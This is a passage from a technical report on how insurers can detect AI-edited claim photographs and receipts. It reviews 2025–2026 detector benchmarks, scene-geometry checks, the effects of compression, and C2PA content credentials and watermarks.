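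Regeneration also leaves its own traces, because a decoder enlarging its grid into a full picture creates relationships between neighbouring pixels that a camera would not. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) describes a detector that looks for these relationships in squares of 2 × 2 pixels. Other detectors add a simple classifier to CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They rely less on individual pixels and more on general features of the picture.

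Both kinds learn from large collections of pictures labelled real or fake. Tan and colleagues ran three detectors that output a probability, and set the threshold at 0.5. A score of 0.9 for the hatchback would not mean a 90% chance that the claim is false, because the score doesn't account for how common false claims are among those the insurer receives. It also doesn't show whether an AI tool added a dent or removed a passer-by.

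A detector may also flag a photograph because software has redrawn it, even if nothing in it is false. Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through an encoder and decoder, which redrew them without editing their content, and one detector flagged 91% of the results as fake. If an honest driver sharpens a dark photograph with an AI tool, a detector could flag it for the same reason, yet it may miss a small edit in an otherwise untouched photograph. Detectors also tend to do worse on images from generators that were not covered in their training data.

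### Light, shadow and reflection

Some checks rely on the geometry of the scene. In sunlight, a line from any point on a shadow through the point on the object that casts it leads towards the sun, so all such lines in a photograph should meet at one point or run parallel. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror should also converge. An examiner can draw these lines and look for one that doesn't fit.

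The mirror test does not apply directly to car doors because they are curved, but their reflections can still reveal an edit. A real dent bends the reflection of the driveway and moves the highlights, and its shading should be consistent with the shadows on the ground. An AI editor may add a plausible dent but leave the reflected edge of the garage straight. The mismatched reflections in Allianz's flooded-kitchen photograph were a similar fault.

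Reflections and shadows are large features, so they survive the loss of fine detail that ruins noise and compression checks. But they provide little evidence on a cloudy day, on a dirty car or in a close-up with nothing to reflect, and editing software is getting better at lighting. SWGDE acknowledges that judging a scene is subjective. It wants a second qualified examiner to review the result, and examiners to be told as little as possible about irrelevant parts of the case. An examiner who has heard that the driver made three claims last year may be more likely to judge a shadow suspicious.

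Vision-language models, which accept images and answer in words, can look for the same faults. *AIGI-Holmes* (2025) instructs a model to check for inconsistent shadows, unreadable text and parallel lines that fail to converge. The model gives reasons that a claims handler can check against the picture. It may still describe a fault that isn't there, especially when it is told that the picture is fake, as it is for the AI-generated examples in *AIGI-Holmes*.

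### What apps and upload forms do to honest photographs

Messaging and social media services shrink and recompress pictures to save storage and bandwidth. Dell'Anna and colleagues measured these changes by sending 60,000 pictures, 20,000 of them real, through three services. Facebook reduced pictures to 720 pixels wide, X to 1,200 pixels wide, and Telegram to 800 pixels high. All three usually saved the result again as a JPEG, and Facebook varied the quality from picture to picture.

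A typical phone photograph is 4,032 pixels wide. Shrinking it to a width of 1,200 leaves about 9% as many pixels, each a blend of about 11 old ones. This blending averages away much of the sensor noise and destroys the original compression grid, and saving the result as a JPEG adds a new grid. An insurer's upload form that shrinks pictures will have a similar effect on every claimant's photographs.

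A genuine photograph of a real dent sent through WhatsApp may reach the forensic software with no location, no usable sensor pattern and signs of repeated saving. Software that treats missing traces as suspicious will flag genuine photographs sent this way. SWGDE similarly notes that failing to link a picture to a particular camera does not rule out that the camera took it. Asking the claimant for the original file is a sensible next step, though some people will have deleted it or changed phones.

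### Comparisons that need no forensics

An insurer can also check a claim without analysing the pixels. If it has pictures of the hatchback from when the policy began, it can see whether the door was already damaged. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) suggests comparing images from before and after an event to separate existing deterioration from new damage. If the dent was invented, this comparison would support the driver's false claim, because the old pictures would show an undamaged door and the new one would show a dent.

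The repair estimate is a better test, because a garage that inspects the car will find no dent. A garage that has only the photograph may still notice that the damage does not fit a blow from another car's bumper. If the driver takes cash instead of a repair, the insurer can ask for an inspection or a photograph of the same door next to that day's newspaper.

Weather records can contradict a picture that supposedly shows the scene of an accident, for example if the ground looks dry but the records show heavy rain at the time. They don't help with a photograph taken at home three days later. Vehicle data could show whether the car was at the supermarket on Saturday, if the car has a tracking device and the insurer has a right to the records. A gentle knock may not register as an impact, so the lack of a recorded impact proves little.

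Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing GPT-4V(ision) for Insurance*, tried such comparisons on GPT-4V, an early general-purpose OpenAI model that could take both pictures and text. They tested it on a few examples of each task. In one, they asked whether photos of a damaged car and an undamaged one showed the same vehicle. The model classed a Tesla Model X and a Model Y as probably the same car, and it also failed to tell a BMW X5 from an X2. That kind of error would help a fraudster who uses a photo of a similar car, as in Allianz's Mercedes case.

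It did better at comparing an accident report with a photograph. It detected that the twisted chassis and wiring damage described in the report were missing from the photograph, but it could not determine whether the airbags had gone off (they had not). In a separate test, it described the weather in a photograph of a crash on a snowy morning as overcast with possible recent precipitation.

The trial was a set of examples with no measured error rates, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4V. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) describes a vision-language model that was trained further on labelled pictures of car damage. The model classified damage about as well as conventional image software and could also describe it, for example by distinguishing minor damage to a side window from a shattered windscreen. The same work mentions INS-MMBench, a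 collection of insurance images for testing models on a wider range of tasks. A model that describes damage well would accurately describe the hatchback's dent whether or not the dent exists.

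## Tests of detectors on newer generators

Detectors usually do well on fakes from the image generators they were trained on. Claimants use whatever editing tool is on their phone, which may have come out last month, so insurers need to know how a detector performs on other generators. In 2026 several research groups published benchmarks (fixed collections of real and fake pictures for comparing detectors) that test this. Detectors did badly when tested as released. Further training on one generator's output often helped a great deal with that generator and much less with others.

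### Wholly generated images

In August 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind GPT4o-Receipt, tested detectors on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 (*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*). They collected 726 real images and made 726 fakes with each generator, using three methods. For direct generation, they typed a description. For reconstruction, one model described a real picture and the generator drew a new picture from that description. For local editing, they gave the generator a real picture and an instruction to change part of it, such as the text on a receipt. Local editing is the closest to adding a dent to a car door, but the published results combine all three methods, so they don't show which was hardest to detect.

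The four recent detectors in the test classify 91% to 98% of images correctly on two older benchmarks. They scored 57% to 83% on GPT-Image-2 and 72% to 81% on Nano Banana 2, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also shrank every picture to 320 × 320 pixels, compressed it and blurred it slightly, which may explain some of the drop.

One detector, PGC, flagged 80.6% of the real photographs of natural scenes, animals and interiors as fake, and missed 61.1% of GPT-Image-2's fakes of the same kind. The false alarm rate is uncertain, because accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply about 49% in the comparison with GPT-Image-2 and 93% in the comparison with Nano Banana 2. Any of these rates would be too high for the detector to be useful to an insurer.

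In September, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) published *REALIS*, a much larger benchmark of 1.43 million images, some real and the rest made by 42 generators. They had a model describe each real photograph and gave the description to three or four generators, so that the fakes showed the same subjects as the real pictures. Otherwise, a detector could score well by picking up differences in subject, such as more sunsets and fewer car parks among the fakes. They also applied the same limits on brightness, complexity and quality to the real and generated images.

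The hardest part of the collection uses 16 generators, most of them released in 2025 or 2026. The researchers chose pictures whose subjects, objects and quality were about equally common among the real and the generated images. They didn't use detectors to choose the pictures, since that would have built the weaknesses of today's detectors into the test.

The researchers compared off-the-shelf detectors, detectors they had fine-tuned (trained further) on part of the collection, and general vision-language models with no special training for the task. On the hard pictures from seven open-source generators, the better off-the-shelf detectors had an average AUC of 0.72, the better vision-language models 0.73 and the better fine-tuned detectors 0.87. When the researchers degraded the same pictures, the averages fell to 0.54, 0.59 and 0.65.

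The figure of 0.54, barely better than guessing, therefore applies under three conditions together. The detectors had no training on the collection, the fakes came from strong recent generators and closely resembled the real photographs, and every file had been processed with one to five kinds of change, such as compression, blur, noise or cropping. The processing usually ended by shrinking the picture to 30% to 80% of its size.

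The vision-language models were all publicly downloadable, and the largest was Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters. Leading commercial models may do better, as Claude and Gemini did on receipts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

The fine-tuned detectors in the September test were trained on images from 19 generators. On a set of mostly older generators, their average AUC was 0.87 for generators they had trained on and 0.85 for the others. On a second set, they did very slightly better on the generators they had not trained on. Training on many generators therefore seems to teach a detector features that also appear in images from other generators.

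On the hard pictures, however, the fine-tuned detectors had an average AUC of 0.75 for open-source generators and 0.74 for commercial ones. Among the open-source generators, the average ranged from 0.86 for one version of Stable Diffusion to 0.64 for Kandinsky 5. Among the commercial ones, it ranged from 0.83 for Google's Imagen 4 Ultra to 0.66 for Recraft V4. Picture quality did not explain the order. HiDream's pictures won most often in automated comparisons of quality, but they were fairly easy to detect.

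Mareen and colleagues found a similar spread when they tested 17 whole-image detectors on photographs in which AI had repainted a selected area and redrawn the rest. Eleven detectors had an AUC above 0.8 on edits from at least one of two Stable Diffusion models, but only four of them stayed above 0.8 on all the edits made with FLUX, a newer family of generators. B-Free, a detector trained on Stable Diffusion's output, fell from almost perfect scores to between 0.77 and 0.88.

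One of the four, PatchCraft, scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on FLUX, even though its developers had trained it only on pictures from ProGAN, a much older type of generator. A detector trained on old data can therefore still work on some newer generators, but nobody could have predicted from PatchCraft's training which ones it would handle.

### False alarms and thresholds

A detector can have a high AUC even if its threshold is badly chosen. Gushchin and colleagues ran the fine-tuned detectors at the usual threshold of 0.5. The detectors flagged an average of 16% of real images, though some flagged fewer than 1% and one flagged more than half. They detected an average of 69% of the generated images in the test set of older generators and 45% of the hard pictures.

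The clearest example of the problem is a detector called LASTED, which caught only 12% of the fakes among the hard pictures because it scored almost every image, real or fake, below the threshold of 0.5. Its AUC on those pictures was 0.81, meaning it ranked fakes above real photographs fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught more fakes. To find the right threshold, though, an insurer would have to run the detector on many of its own genuine photographs.

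### Compression and resizing

The processing in the September test was harsher than most claim photographs will undergo, and some of the chains included heavy noise or deliberate attacks on detectors. But milder processing also reduced detection performance. In a separate trial of vision-language models, the average AUC fell from about 0.84 on untouched files to 0.71 at the weakest setting and 0.68 at the strongest, so most of the loss had already occurred at the weakest setting.

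Repeated compression made detectors perform worse even at its lowest strength, while changes of colour or brightness had less effect. This is a problem for insurers, because messaging apps and upload forms often compress photographs again.

Conventional detectors generally missed more fakes and flagged more real photographs when files had been processed. The vision-language models also flagged more real photographs, but they caught more fakes. An insurer that counted only the fakes caught might think that compression had improved these models.

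Processing also changed which detector was best. DMID did best on clean files, but its AUC fell to 0.63 after processing, while UFD, which had trailed it, still scored about 0.76. An insurer that compares products on original files could easily buy one that does worse on processed files.

Training can make detectors much less sensitive to moderate compression. In *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) shrank pictures to between 50% and 90% of their size, compressed them once and enlarged them again. Their strongest fine-tuned detectors lost at most 0.02 in AUC. The training data had included some pictures processed in the same way, and an insurer could similarly train a detector on pictures that had passed through its own upload form.

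### Edits made from typed instructions

In November, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues tested detectors on the kind of edit a driver could use to add a dent (*Seeing the Edit*, 2026). They used 1,950 real photographs and 1,950 that the original Nano Banana model had edited from typed instructions. They gave both sets similar sizes and the same final compression so that a detector could not tell them apart by file type.

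As released, no detector had an AUC above 0.58. SIDA, which had the highest AUC, flagged 3.4% of the edited pictures and 1.4% of the real ones, so in practice it would pass nearly everything. PIM, which came second, flagged 94% of the edited pictures but also 89% of the real ones, so it would send nearly every claimant to an investigator.

The researchers then fine-tuned three forensic detectors on 10,000 edits, each paired with its original photograph. The detectors' AUCs rose to between 0.99 and 1.00, and one detector, MVSS-Net, flagged every edited picture and no real ones. The detectors did equally well on three types of edit that the researchers had left out of the training data, such as moving an object.

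The improvement did not extend to other editing tools. The three detectors' AUCs fell to between 0.41 and 0.70 when Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit edited the same photographs with the same instructions. At their usual thresholds, the detectors flagged between 2% and 43% of these edits. On 18 further editors, they mostly performed close to chance. The main exception was Nano Banana Pro, a later model in the same family as the model that generated the training data, on which MVSS-Net had an AUC of 0.85.

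The networks that Mareen and colleagues trained to mark altered areas had the same weakness. One trained on FLUX edits scored between 0.76 and 0.89 out of 1 on such edits, but no more than 0.20 on edits by the two Stable Diffusion models.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a detector's explanation makes its verdict more reliable. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model to give a verdict and mark the edited area, and it had an AUC of 0.93. When they trained the same model to write its reasons before its verdict, the AUC fell to 0.53. Its verdict depended on whichever part of the picture it had cited, even if nothing there was fake. When it wrongly flagged a real photograph, painting over the cited area changed the verdict about two-thirds of the time. A claims handler who receives a fluent explanation citing a suspicious reflection should therefore check the reflection before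 relying on the explanation.

### What a processing-matched control rules out

A detector that separates edited photographs from untouched ones may be responding to the false content, such as an added dent, or to changes the editing tool made when it redrew the whole picture.

A processing-matched control shows whether a detector is responding to an added dent or only to the processing. The control is the same photograph, redrawn, resized and compressed in the same way but without the dent. If the dented version scores higher, the shared processing cannot be the reason. Similar scores mean that the detector has detected only the processing.

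Nguyen and colleagues made a version of this test from 630 Nano Banana edits. In one set, they pasted the original pixels back over the altered area, which removed the false content but kept the tool's faint changes everywhere else. In a second set, they pasted only the altered area into the original photograph. They processed both sets in the same way and compared them with the original photographs.

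The fine-tuned TruFor detector had an AUC of 0.82 on the pictures with no false content and 0.72 on those with all of it. For MVSS-Net, the figures were 0.99 and 0.92. Both detectors had learned mainly to recognise pictures that Nano Banana had redrawn, which explains why they did well on new types of edit but badly on new editors. The tests did not show whether the detectors were reacting to the redrawing, to the invisible watermark that Google adds, or to both.

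The July benchmark by Uluirmak and Kurban includes such controls for each kind of edit. It contains 25,624 images, made from 2,485 photographs of people, vehicles, animals and everyday objects. In most of the fakes, software has kept the subject and replaced the background, as a claimant might do to move a damaged car from a driveway to the scene of a supposed collision. The others have a smaller change, such as an object added or removed. The control for a pasted background is the subject pasted onto a resized copy of its own background, and the control for a generated background is the original photograph passed through the generator's encoder and decoder.

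None of the seven detectors had an AUC above 0.745 as released. B-Free was the best. On edits from three generators that the researchers had reserved for testing, its AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 when they compared the edits with untouched photographs, but between 0.77 and 0.88 when they compared the edits with their own controls. At its chosen threshold, B-Free flagged 35% of untouched photographs and 94% of harmless pictures that had been through an encoder and decoder.

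Fine-tuning helped here as well. Mesorch, the best fine-tuned detector from earlier research, had an AUC of 0.95 and caught 88% of the fakes. It flagged about 6% of untouched photographs and about 6% of controls, which shows that the gain was not just sensitivity to processing. On the reserved generators, its AUC was 0.90.

Small changes remained difficult to detect. Mesorch's AUC was 0.78 for separating pictures with an added or removed object from their controls. This is probably a better indication of how well it would detect fake dents than its result for whole backgrounds. Training Mesorch on the controls as well, so that it learned to score each edit above its control, raised the AUC to 0.86.

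A control doesn't show whether a detector will recognise an unfamiliar generator, or whether an edit matters to the claim, since people also replace backgrounds for reasons such as hiding an untidy garage. It can also introduce an error. In the first version of this benchmark, the untouched photographs were in a lossless format, while the controls were JPEGs. A simple program that used only file properties, such as format and size, flagged 30% of the untouched photographs and every control. The researchers had earlier mistakenly attributed much of this difference to sensitivity to processing. An insurer running its own trial could repeat the mistake by comparing JPEGs from customers' phones with PNG files straight from an image generator.

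### Receipts and other documents

Most detectors were trained on photographs of scenes and objects, and they do worse on photographs of documents. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Beyond Natural Images*, using 545 photographs of documents, including receipts, tickets and books, and 545 ordinary photographs. AI models redrew every picture at several strengths. The researchers set the threshold for each of six detectors so that it flagged 5% of the real pictures.

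At that false alarm rate, the best detector, DDA, caught 73% of the redrawn photographs and 59% of the redrawn documents. B-Free caught 65% and 51%. The six detectors averaged about 42% and 36%, and their AUCs were about 0.07 lower on documents than on photographs. The lightest changes were especially hard to detect. DDA caught only 23% of the documents that FLUX redrew at its lowest strength.

Part of the explanation is that most of a receipt is blank paper. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle of the picture, which may contain little or no print. When the researchers moved the square to 25 positions, the scores varied more within documents than within ordinary photographs. B-Free caught 43% of fakes when it examined areas without text and 53% when it examined areas with a moderate amount. Running a detector over the printed lines as well as the centre is therefore an easy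 improvement. The researchers also used text density to guide training, which raised average accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the best existing method.

This comparison used redrawn pages, so it provides little evidence about a genuine invoice with one altered total. Zhang and colleagues' test of GPT-Image-2 includes local edits to documents, mixed with other fakes. The four existing detectors caught between 42% and 86% of GPT-Image-2's fake receipts, tables and web pages, and their accuracy figures imply false alarm rates of 5% to 19%. The researchers' own detector, which was designed with documents in mind and trained on half of the collection, caught 81% of these fakes and 97% of the fake natural scenes, with an implied false alarm rate of 5% to 7%.

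None of these tools adds up the prices on a receipt. That check worked well in GPT4o-Receipt, and it can be done without knowing which generator made the picture.

### Results by type of fake

The first AUC column in this table gives results for each benchmark's standard files, which in several cases already had some compression. The second gives results for files that the researchers then degraded. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

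| Type of fake | Test | Detectors | Generator in training data? | AUC, standard files | AUC, degraded files | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wholly generated, mostly older generators | Gushchin and colleagues | All fine-tuned | Yes | 0.87 | – | 16% |
| | | All fine-tuned | No | 0.85 | – | 16% |
| Wholly generated, hard pictures | Gushchin and colleagues | Better fine-tuned | No | 0.87 | 0.65 | – |
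| | | Better vision-language models | No | 0.73 | 0.59 | – |
| | | Better off-the-shelf | No | 0.72 | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, generated and edited | Zhang and colleagues | Four existing | No | Accuracy 57–83% | – | Up to 81% or more |
| Repainted area, whole picture redrawn | Mareen and colleagues | B-Free | Same or related | 0.99–1.00 | – | – |
| | | B-Free | No | 0.77–0.88 | – | – |
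| Background replaced or edited | Uluirmak and Kurban | Seven off-the-shelf | No | 0.50–0.75 | 0.50–0.75 | 35–100% |
| | | Mesorch, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.95 | 0.93 | 6% |
| | | Mesorch, fine-tuned | No | 0.90 | – | – |
| Edits from typed instructions | Nguyen and colleagues | Seven off-the-shelf forensic | No | 0.43–0.58 | – | 1–89% |
| | | Three fine-tuned | Yes | 0.99–1.00 | – | 0–5% |
| | | Three fine-tuned | No | 0.41–0.70 | – | – |
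| Redrawn photographs | Fu and colleagues | Six off-the-shelf | Mostly no | 0.56–0.93 | – | 5% (fixed) |
| Redrawn documents | Fu and colleagues | Six off-the-shelf | Mostly no | 0.40–0.87 | – | 5% (fixed) |

Comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons between tests, because each group chose its own pictures and detectors. For example, among edits from unfamiliar generators, Mesorch kept an AUC of 0.90 on replaced backgrounds, while the three detectors trained on Nano Banana fell to 0.70 or lower on another editor's output. The tests used different types of edit, and Mesorch had been trained on several editing methods and on harmless processed pictures as well as fakes.

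### How far the results apply to claims

There appears to be no public benchmark of real claim photographs, and no independent test with published scores of the products that insurers buy. Tan and colleagues' collection includes damaged cars and receipts, but its fakes are wholly generated. Milliman tried several tools on edited pictures of car damage but gave no scores. Insurers need to use general benchmarks to estimate how well detectors would work on claim photographs, and some findings transfer better than others.

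The subject of the picture seems to affect detection less than the generator does. When Gushchin and colleagues averaged their results by type of content, the AUC varied by about 0.05, compared with 0.31 between generators. A detector that fails on a new generator's pictures of pets and kitchens will therefore probably fail on its pictures of cars too, although documents are clearly a special case.

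False alarm rates transfer less well to unfamiliar subjects. Uluirmak and Kurban left photographs of animals out of the training data, then tested the detectors on them. Mesorch's AUC hardly changed, but its false alarm rate on untouched photographs and controls was 13%, about twice its rate on familiar subjects. The rate for the researchers' own detector rose from about 10% to 35%. A threshold that works on a supplier's test pictures could produce far more false alarms on close-ups of muddy bodywork.

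The largest gap is in edit size, because no benchmark here consists of small dents, cracks and scratches added to otherwise genuine photographs of cars. Such damage occupies little of the picture, and the fine-tuned detectors did worst on small edits. But if the claimant's tool redraws the whole photograph, a detector trained on that tool may flag even a tiny added dent, because it detects the redrawing. The insurer would then know which tool somebody had used but not what they had changed.

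The tests gave each detector one picture at a time, without the rest of a claim file, as the quizzes did with people. Most of the detectors were academic programs. A commercial supplier may combine several detectors, retrain them every month and use pictures from its customers' claims. Outsiders currently can't tell whether its product is much better than anything in the table or no better at all.

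### Accuracy claims and the case for retraining

In the November test, MVSS-Net classified all of the nearly 4,000 images correctly after training on the same editor. Its AUC was 0.69 on another company's editor, and the released version, without that training, flagged 72% of real photographs. A supplier's claim of 99% accuracy could therefore be true, but it means little unless the supplier also states which generators it covers, how recent they are, what had been done to the files and how many genuine photographs the detector flagged.

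Frequent retraining is still the best way these studies found to handle new generators. It raised TruFor's AUC on Nano Banana edits from 0.47 to 0.99, and Mesorch's on altered backgrounds from 0.74 to 0.95. It is also inexpensive. Uluirmak and Kurban trained on fewer than 13,000 images, using a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Google first charged developers four US cents an image for Nano Banana, and at that price 10,000 edits would cost about $400. A supplier could afford to retrain its detector within days of each important new editor's release, and an insurer that paid once for a detector and never updated it would lose more than it saved.

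The content of a detector's training data matters as much as how often the detector is retrained. Nguyen and colleagues increased their model's training data from about 14,000 Nano Banana edits to about 70,000. Its AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on Nano Banana and from 0.67 to 0.72 on Qwen-Image-Edit, but stayed below 0.5 on an older DALL-E 2 collection. In the September benchmark, which had 19 generators in its training data, detection was almost as good on unfamiliar generators as on familiar ones of similar difficulty. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that suppliers should spend their money on images from a wide range of generators rather than on more images from one.

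Retraining always starts after a new tool is available, so for some time the detector will not have been trained on that tool's images. Retraining can also change how often the detector flags genuine photographs, so a supplier should report the false alarm rate again after each update.

An insurer could check such reports with a small test of its own. It could take 500 photographs of cars that a garage has inspected and ask staff to make two more versions of each with several current AI tools, one with extra damage and one with only a harmless change, such as better lighting. All three versions would go through the insurer's normal upload form, and the supplier would not see them in advance. The harmless versions would show whether the detector was responding to false damage or only to the use of AI. If it flagged none of the 500 untouched photographs, its actual false alarm rate on such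 pictures could still be as high as about 0.6%.

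## Signed photographs and watermarks

A signed photograph carries a record that the camera made when it took the picture, and this record shows whether anyone has changed the file since. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The standard is also known as C2PA, and the group calls the records Content Credentials. Watermarks, by contrast, come from image generators, which hide them in their output so that software can later recognise the pictures as AI-generated.

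### How a phone signs a damage photograph

Suppose a driver photographs a dented car door with a phone that supports the standard. C2PA sets out the process in a public explainer, and for this photograph it would go roughly as follows:

1. The phone computes a cryptographic hash of the image.
2. It writes a record, or manifest, that contains the hash and some statements about the picture, such as when the camera took it and whether AI was involved.
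3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that stays on the phone.
4. It puts the record, the signature and a certificate into the image file.
5. When the file reaches the insurer, software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list.

Even a tiny change to a file gives it a completely different cryptographic hash. With SHA-256, one of the hashes that C2PA uses, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a hash beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25.

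The signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved the record. In an example with small numbers, the phone's private key is 7 and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. If the hash of the record is 4, the phone raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The insurer's software raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody changes the record so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Real keys are far too long for anyone to work out the private key from the public one.

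The insurer also has to know whose key it is. C2PA (2025) chose X.509 certificates, which secure websites also use. In each certificate, an organisation called a certification authority signs a statement that the key belongs to a particular product. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, products that conform to the standard must use a certificate traceable to an authority on C2PA's list, and conforming checkers must consult that list. A picture signed with a home-made certificate could have a correct hash and signature, and only checking the trust list would reveal the problem.

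### Edits and missing records

| What happens after signing | What the insurer's check finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The hash and signature match, and the issuer is on the trust list |
| Ordinary software changes one pixel and leaves the record in place | The hash no longer matches, so the image has changed since signing |
| An editor that supports C2PA adds a dent with AI | A new valid record from the editor, which lists the AI edit and includes the camera's record as an earlier step |
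| A messaging app shrinks the picture and drops the record | Nothing to check |

A failed hash check does not show what changed. Brightening a photograph would trigger the same warning as enlarging a dent in it.

Editing software that supports the standard leaves a more useful trail, but the edited file usually doesn't include the camera's original picture, so the insurer can't recheck the camera's record against the original pixels. The insurer has to trust that the software did this when it opened the picture. It also still has to ask the driver for the original to see the door without the dent.

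The history can have gaps too, even when the record is valid. C2PA gives the example of someone who crops a picture in a program that does not support the standard and then opens it in one that does. The second program signs the picture as it stands and, in C2PA's view, implicitly vouches for the crop.

Anyone can remove the record from a photograph. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it again through a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture, much as a perceptual hash finds a reused image. In a claim, this might lead the insurer to the original photograph, without the damage. But it only works if somebody stored the record online, and a driver photographing a dent has little reason to do so. Fingerprint matching can also be attacked, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites security research showing that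 a picture crafted to match another picture's fingerprint can inherit its genuine record.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record shows that a particular product signed this file with this history, and that the parts of the file covered by the hash have not changed since. C2PA does not assess whether the statements in the record are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. In a motor claim, the signer is usually a phone maker, which can vouch for its camera but does not know who owns the car or how it was damaged.

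A driver could add a dent with AI, display the result on a monitor and photograph the monitor. The phone would sign the new picture, and the record would be accurate, because that camera did take that photograph at that time. Developers raised the same objection to Apple's new signing system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony's cameras partly address the problem by recording extra information at the moment of capture, which helps to show that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen (*Camera Authenticity Solution*). This check may have little depth to measure in a close-up of a ceiling or a door panel.

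Receipts are even harder to verify. If someone printed a forged invoice on paper and photographed it, the photograph would have a valid record. A test for depth wouldn't help, because a genuine invoice is flat too.

If the driver instead dents the door with a hammer and photographs the damage, there is no edit or screen to detect. The record would be valid and complete, but the claim would still be false. Sony says its reports do not verify whether "what the photo is claimed to show is true".

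An honest photograph of a real dent may have no record because it was taken on an older phone that doesn't add one. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and says nobody should judge a picture purely on whether it has a record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI images, similarly concludes that missing credentials leave the origin unresolved. An insurer that treated a missing record as a warning would mostly flag people with older or cheaper phones.

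Signed records are more useful against edits and reused images. If the driver adds a dent to a signed photograph, the camera's record no longer matches the picture. If the driver submits last year's photograph of a scratch that the insurer has already paid for, a reliable capture date would show that the photograph is old. The date would not help if the driver took a new photograph of the same scratch.

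### Watermarks from image generators

The best-known watermark for AI images is Google's SynthID, and 9to5Mac reports that other companies, including OpenAI, have adopted it. Such watermarks usually use two neural networks. One changes pixels across the whole picture by amounts too small to see, and the other learns to recognise the resulting pattern. Developers train them on cropped, resized and compressed pictures so that the pattern survives ordinary handling.

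The watermark can therefore remain in a picture after an app has deleted the signed record, though it carries much less information. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* describes the two as most useful together, when the watermark links to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

A watermark in a claim photograph is good evidence that the picture passed through a tool that adds it, but it does not normally show what the tool changed. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reported that Apple planned to support SynthID watermarks by the end of the year and include them in most edited images, depending on the edit. A photograph of a real dent from which an honest driver had removed a passer-by could then carry the same watermark as a photograph of an invented dent. Harmlessly edited photographs may be common, since many consumers in Verisk's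 survey had used AI editing tools.

A missing watermark shows little. The tool may not add one, the insurer may not have the right detector for it, or heavy processing may have destroyed it. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 photographs, 20 of them AI fakes. Ten of the fakes come from tools whose watermark the insurer can read, and eight of those watermarks survive the upload. If no honest photograph has a watermark, 992 photographs arrive without one and 12 of them are fake. The absence of a watermark has lowered the chance that a photograph is fake only from 2% to 1.2%. (These numbers are invented.)

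Checking for both kinds of mark can also reveal conflicts between them. A picture can contain a generator's watermark even though its valid signed record does not mention AI. *Authenticated Contradictions* examines such conflicts, which an insurer would miss if it checked only the record. The conflict does not show which is wrong, but it gives a claims handler a specific reason to ask for the original.

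### Which devices and generators take part

C2PA released version 2.5 of its standard on 9 October 2026. It also runs a conformance programme, which certifies products that follow the standard. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes a soft launch in June 2025, and the full launch followed in October. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reported that the programme would begin with two levels of assurance and that applicants would at first declare their own compliance.

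Products from before the programme used an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Certificates on it remain valid until they expire, so for now a checker may have to use both lists.

| Product | What it adds | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Pixel 10 phones | C2PA record | Yes |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Apple's own signature, on a separate copy of the photo | No |
| Supported Sony cameras | C2PA record and Sony's own signature | No, needs a licence at $24.99 a year |
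| Nikon Z6III camera | C2PA record, until Nikon suspended the service in 2025 | – |
| OpenAI's image generator | C2PA record and SynthID | Yes |
| Google's Gemini image generator | C2PA record and SynthID | Yes |
| Adobe Firefly | C2PA record | Yes |

Google's camera app also supports C2PA on Pixels as old as the Pixel 8, and Vivo's does so on its X300 and X500 phones. Dedicated cameras began signing pictures earlier. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do so, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But by mid-2026 no dedicated camera had passed the conformance programme, and a checker that uses only the official trust list may not treat their signatures as trusted. This matters little to a motor insurer, since few people photograph car damage with a dedicated camera.

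Image generators are further along than phones in adding C2PA records. OpenAI has added them since February 2024 and Google's Gemini since August 2025, and both use certificates on the official list. Several others, including the FLUX service and SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine, add records but have no certificate on either list. Programs that people run on their own computers don't have to add anything.

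At present, a record is more likely to show that a picture came from a large company's AI tool than that a photograph of a dent is genuine. Someone who wants to deceive an insurer has an obvious reason to remove a record of AI generation, and most honest claimants have no way to produce a record showing that their photographs are real.

### What uploading does to the record

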